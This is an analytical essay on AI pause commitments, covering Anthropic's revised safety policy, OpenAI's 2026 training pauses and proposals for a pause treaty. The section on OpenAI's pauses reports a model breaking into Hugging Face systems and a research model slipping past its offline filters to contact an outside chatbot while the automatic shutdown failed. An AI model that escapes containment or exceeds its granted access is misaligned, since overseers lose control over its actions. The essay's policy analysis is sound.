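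Williams and Freund also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports and goals that came with it. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. This is consistent with that fear, but it does not show that those companies were following Anthropic.

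Their final view was still more positive than their first reaction. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept the promise, it would have had to fall behind its rivals or use the escape clause, and using the clause would have tempted it to understate how much danger its own models added. They preferred an open withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep.

That is a reasonable judgment about honesty, but it implies that the original promise was not credible. The gain from carrying on was enormous, the penalty for breaking the promise was mostly embarrassment, and the escape clause reduced even that, so outsiders had little reason to expect a pause. Such a promise can still do some good, as Karnofsky says the old policy did for Anthropic's work on jailbreaks.

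### What Anthropic still promises

The July 2026 version of the policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
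| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case | Delay until it at least matches their protection |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic thinks this situation is likely, and it is the one in which a promise to pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so Anthropic is free to continue when it lacks that evidence.

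If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The report must compare the company's safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Since April, the policy has also included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. Anthropic said this clarified a freedom it already had. The statement adds no obligation, because a company is always free to stop.

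### OpenAI's two pauses

Karnofsky did not expect any leading AI company to pause alone for a significant time because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six months later, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, though mainly because its models had caused trouble.

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the "Critical" level of its own framework. OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller-scale training continued.

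OpenAI's framework already contained a condition for halting development, and the possible "Critical" result was the kind of finding that condition is for. But OpenAI did not present the pause as required by the framework. It said that it had wanted time to meet its own standards and that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Nobody outside the company could have used the framework to predict when the pause would start or how long it would last.

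OpenAI also adopted a small conditional pause. Its new monitoring system is meant to warn staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the warning is a false alarm, they must stop the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This deadline is well designed because the default is to stop, so a dangerous run can't continue just because staff are undecided.

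It worked badly a month later. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters that kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours, five times the half-hour that staff had to rule out a false alarm, until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reported that a central system could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

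After the escape, OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It announced this on 23 October, when it said it had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. For three weeks, people relying on the company's public statements could not have known that the pause was over. OpenAI both set the condition for resuming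 and decided that it had met it.

The pauses show that a leading developer can halt its most valuable research and later resume it, while keeping its products running. Before August, a company could have argued that competition made such a pause impossible. Neither pause seems to have ruined OpenAI's position, although the company said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays".

These cases are much weaker evidence that OpenAI would keep a promise to pause. It stopped just after its models' behavior had become embarrassing, when continuing would have been unusually damaging. Its systems also had a specific fault that engineers could repair in days. A promise to pause matters most when a model is commercially valuable, nothing has visibly gone wrong, and the missing safeguard might take years to build.

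OpenAI has moved towards setting conditions beforehand. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, the rigorous arguments common in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". If a company has to finish a document before every run, failing to finish it automatically stops the work. However, the same company writes the document and judges whether it is good enough.

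Rivals did not join OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed with staff a voluntary pause alongside rival laboratories, though agreement might be difficult, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Altman also backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. That helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, TechSpot reported. Companies that want to pause together may therefore need a government to permit or order it.

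### Calls for others to act by a date

Outsiders have tried to set deadlines for the companies and governments that would have to act. A company that ignores one of these deadlines can reply that it never agreed to it, so it hasn't broken its word as it would by missing a deadline in even a weak pledge of its own.

| Call | What it asked for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | An immediate pause of at least six months | No leading developer announced one |
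| UN Secretary-General, July 2023 | A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | No treaty |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | No agreement, with weeks left |
| UN Secretary-General, November 2026 | A global framework on AI risks within a year | Pending |

More than 30,000 people signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a 2023 letter organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly.

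The letter specified how long the pause should last but gave no start date beyond "immediately". It also didn't specify how to measure whether an unfinished model was more powerful than GPT-4. That April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. For a while, the company may have been doing roughly what the letter asked, but for its own reasons and with no obligation to continue. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

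The red-lines call had a clearer deadline. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI uses and behaviours should never be allowed and how to enforce the ban. They suggested examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the list to governments. That made it easier for people with different priorities to sign, but it also meant governments had about 15 months to choose and define the limits and agree on enforcement, far less time than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took.

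The end of the year is a natural focal point, but no government faced a penalty for missing the date, and there was no conference on 31 December where ministers would have to explain themselves.

The autonomous weapons target had a more established diplomatic process behind it. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons able to choose and attack people without human control, and regulate other autonomous weapons. Governments had already discussed the subject in Geneva for almost a decade, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 to hold further talks. But the target is almost certain to be missed. The Geneva group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a result, and its task was to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026, not to negotiate the treaty itself.

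Supporters could take the subject to a forum that decides by majority, as the countries that banned landmines did when they left the consensus talks. They would probably get a treaty sooner, but one that some of the countries most likely to build the weapons would not join.

On 23 November 2026 Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on 31 December, and his successor can drop the deadline without breaking a personal commitment. If the General Assembly adopted the same date in a resolution and scheduled a meeting for November 2027, governments would at least have to attend and report what they had done.

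### A pause by treaty

A treaty could require every developer to stop at the same time, which would address Anthropic's complaint about rivals. Some proposals would start the restrictions immediately, including an agreement drafted in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI work. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would limit the computing power used in training. Other proposals would wait for a trigger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes close oversight of all development above a computing threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

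Waiting for a trigger makes the treaty easier to sign, because governments give up nothing until a danger appears. It also postpones the hardest decision until a pause would require the greatest sacrifice. A government whose companies are ahead would then have a strong incentive to dispute the finding that the danger had appeared.

Much depends on how many institutes must agree. Suppose there are five. In a given year each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring a danger, and each would recognise a real one 60 per cent of the time. If they judge independently, the results are:

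| Institutes needed to start a pause | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of catching a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23% | 99% |
| Two | 2% | 91% |
| Three | 0.1% | 68% |

With these numbers, requiring two institutes to agree removes most false alarms and still catches most real dangers. Real institutes would share tests and information, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and a second opinion would help less. They would also answer to governments, so an institute might declare a danger to hold back another country's companies, or stay silent to protect its own.

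An AI treaty could prevent a veto from blocking a pause by using the snapback sanctions on Iran as a model. Two institutes could start a pause, which would go ahead unless members voted to cancel it. Countries that wanted to continue development would then have to persuade other members to vote with them, but they might refuse to join a treaty on those terms.

Inspectors would have to verify both the trigger and the halt. The halt is probably easier to check, because training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could track the chips and monitor their use, though this would become less reliable as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. The trigger would be a dangerous ability in a model that possibly only its developer has seen. Unless the treaty gave inspectors access to unreleased models, they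 would learn of the ability only when the company chose to tell them or when something went wrong.

A long-stop date could prevent governments from arguing about the trigger forever. It would work better as a deadline for members to agree on the tests and appoint the inspectors than as a date for halting all training. If members missed the deadline, a cap on computing power would apply until they finished, and it would have to be moderate enough for governments to let it take effect. The companies would then want the tests settled, as chemical manufacturers did when a hammer provision threatened to close their landfills. If all training had to stop on 1 January 2029 even without evidence of danger, governments would face a costly halt they couldn't justify and would probably postpone it, as the European Union did with its high-risk rules.

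Automatic expiry would also make a treaty easier to accept, as it did with the coffee quotas, but a pause could end before anyone had fixed the problem. If the pause lapsed after six months unless members renewed it, a country that wanted to resume would only have to block the renewal. Its companies could spend the pause buying chips and preparing to train at full speed as soon as it ended. If the pause instead lasted until the institutes declared the model safe, a country that wanted to hold back a rival could withhold its approval indefinitely.

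Campaigners have proposed both time-based and conditional endings. The 2023 letter named a minimum period. In October 2025, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support for building it. The statement did not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

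A treaty could combine a condition with a deadline by letting a pause expire after a year, but allowing a minority of members to extend it once if the missing safeguard still didn't exist. Any further extension would need a majority. Engineers would have a fixed period to work in, and no single country could end the pause early. This would not settle what happens if the safeguard takes ten years, which Anthropic's experience with security against state hackers suggests is a real possibility.
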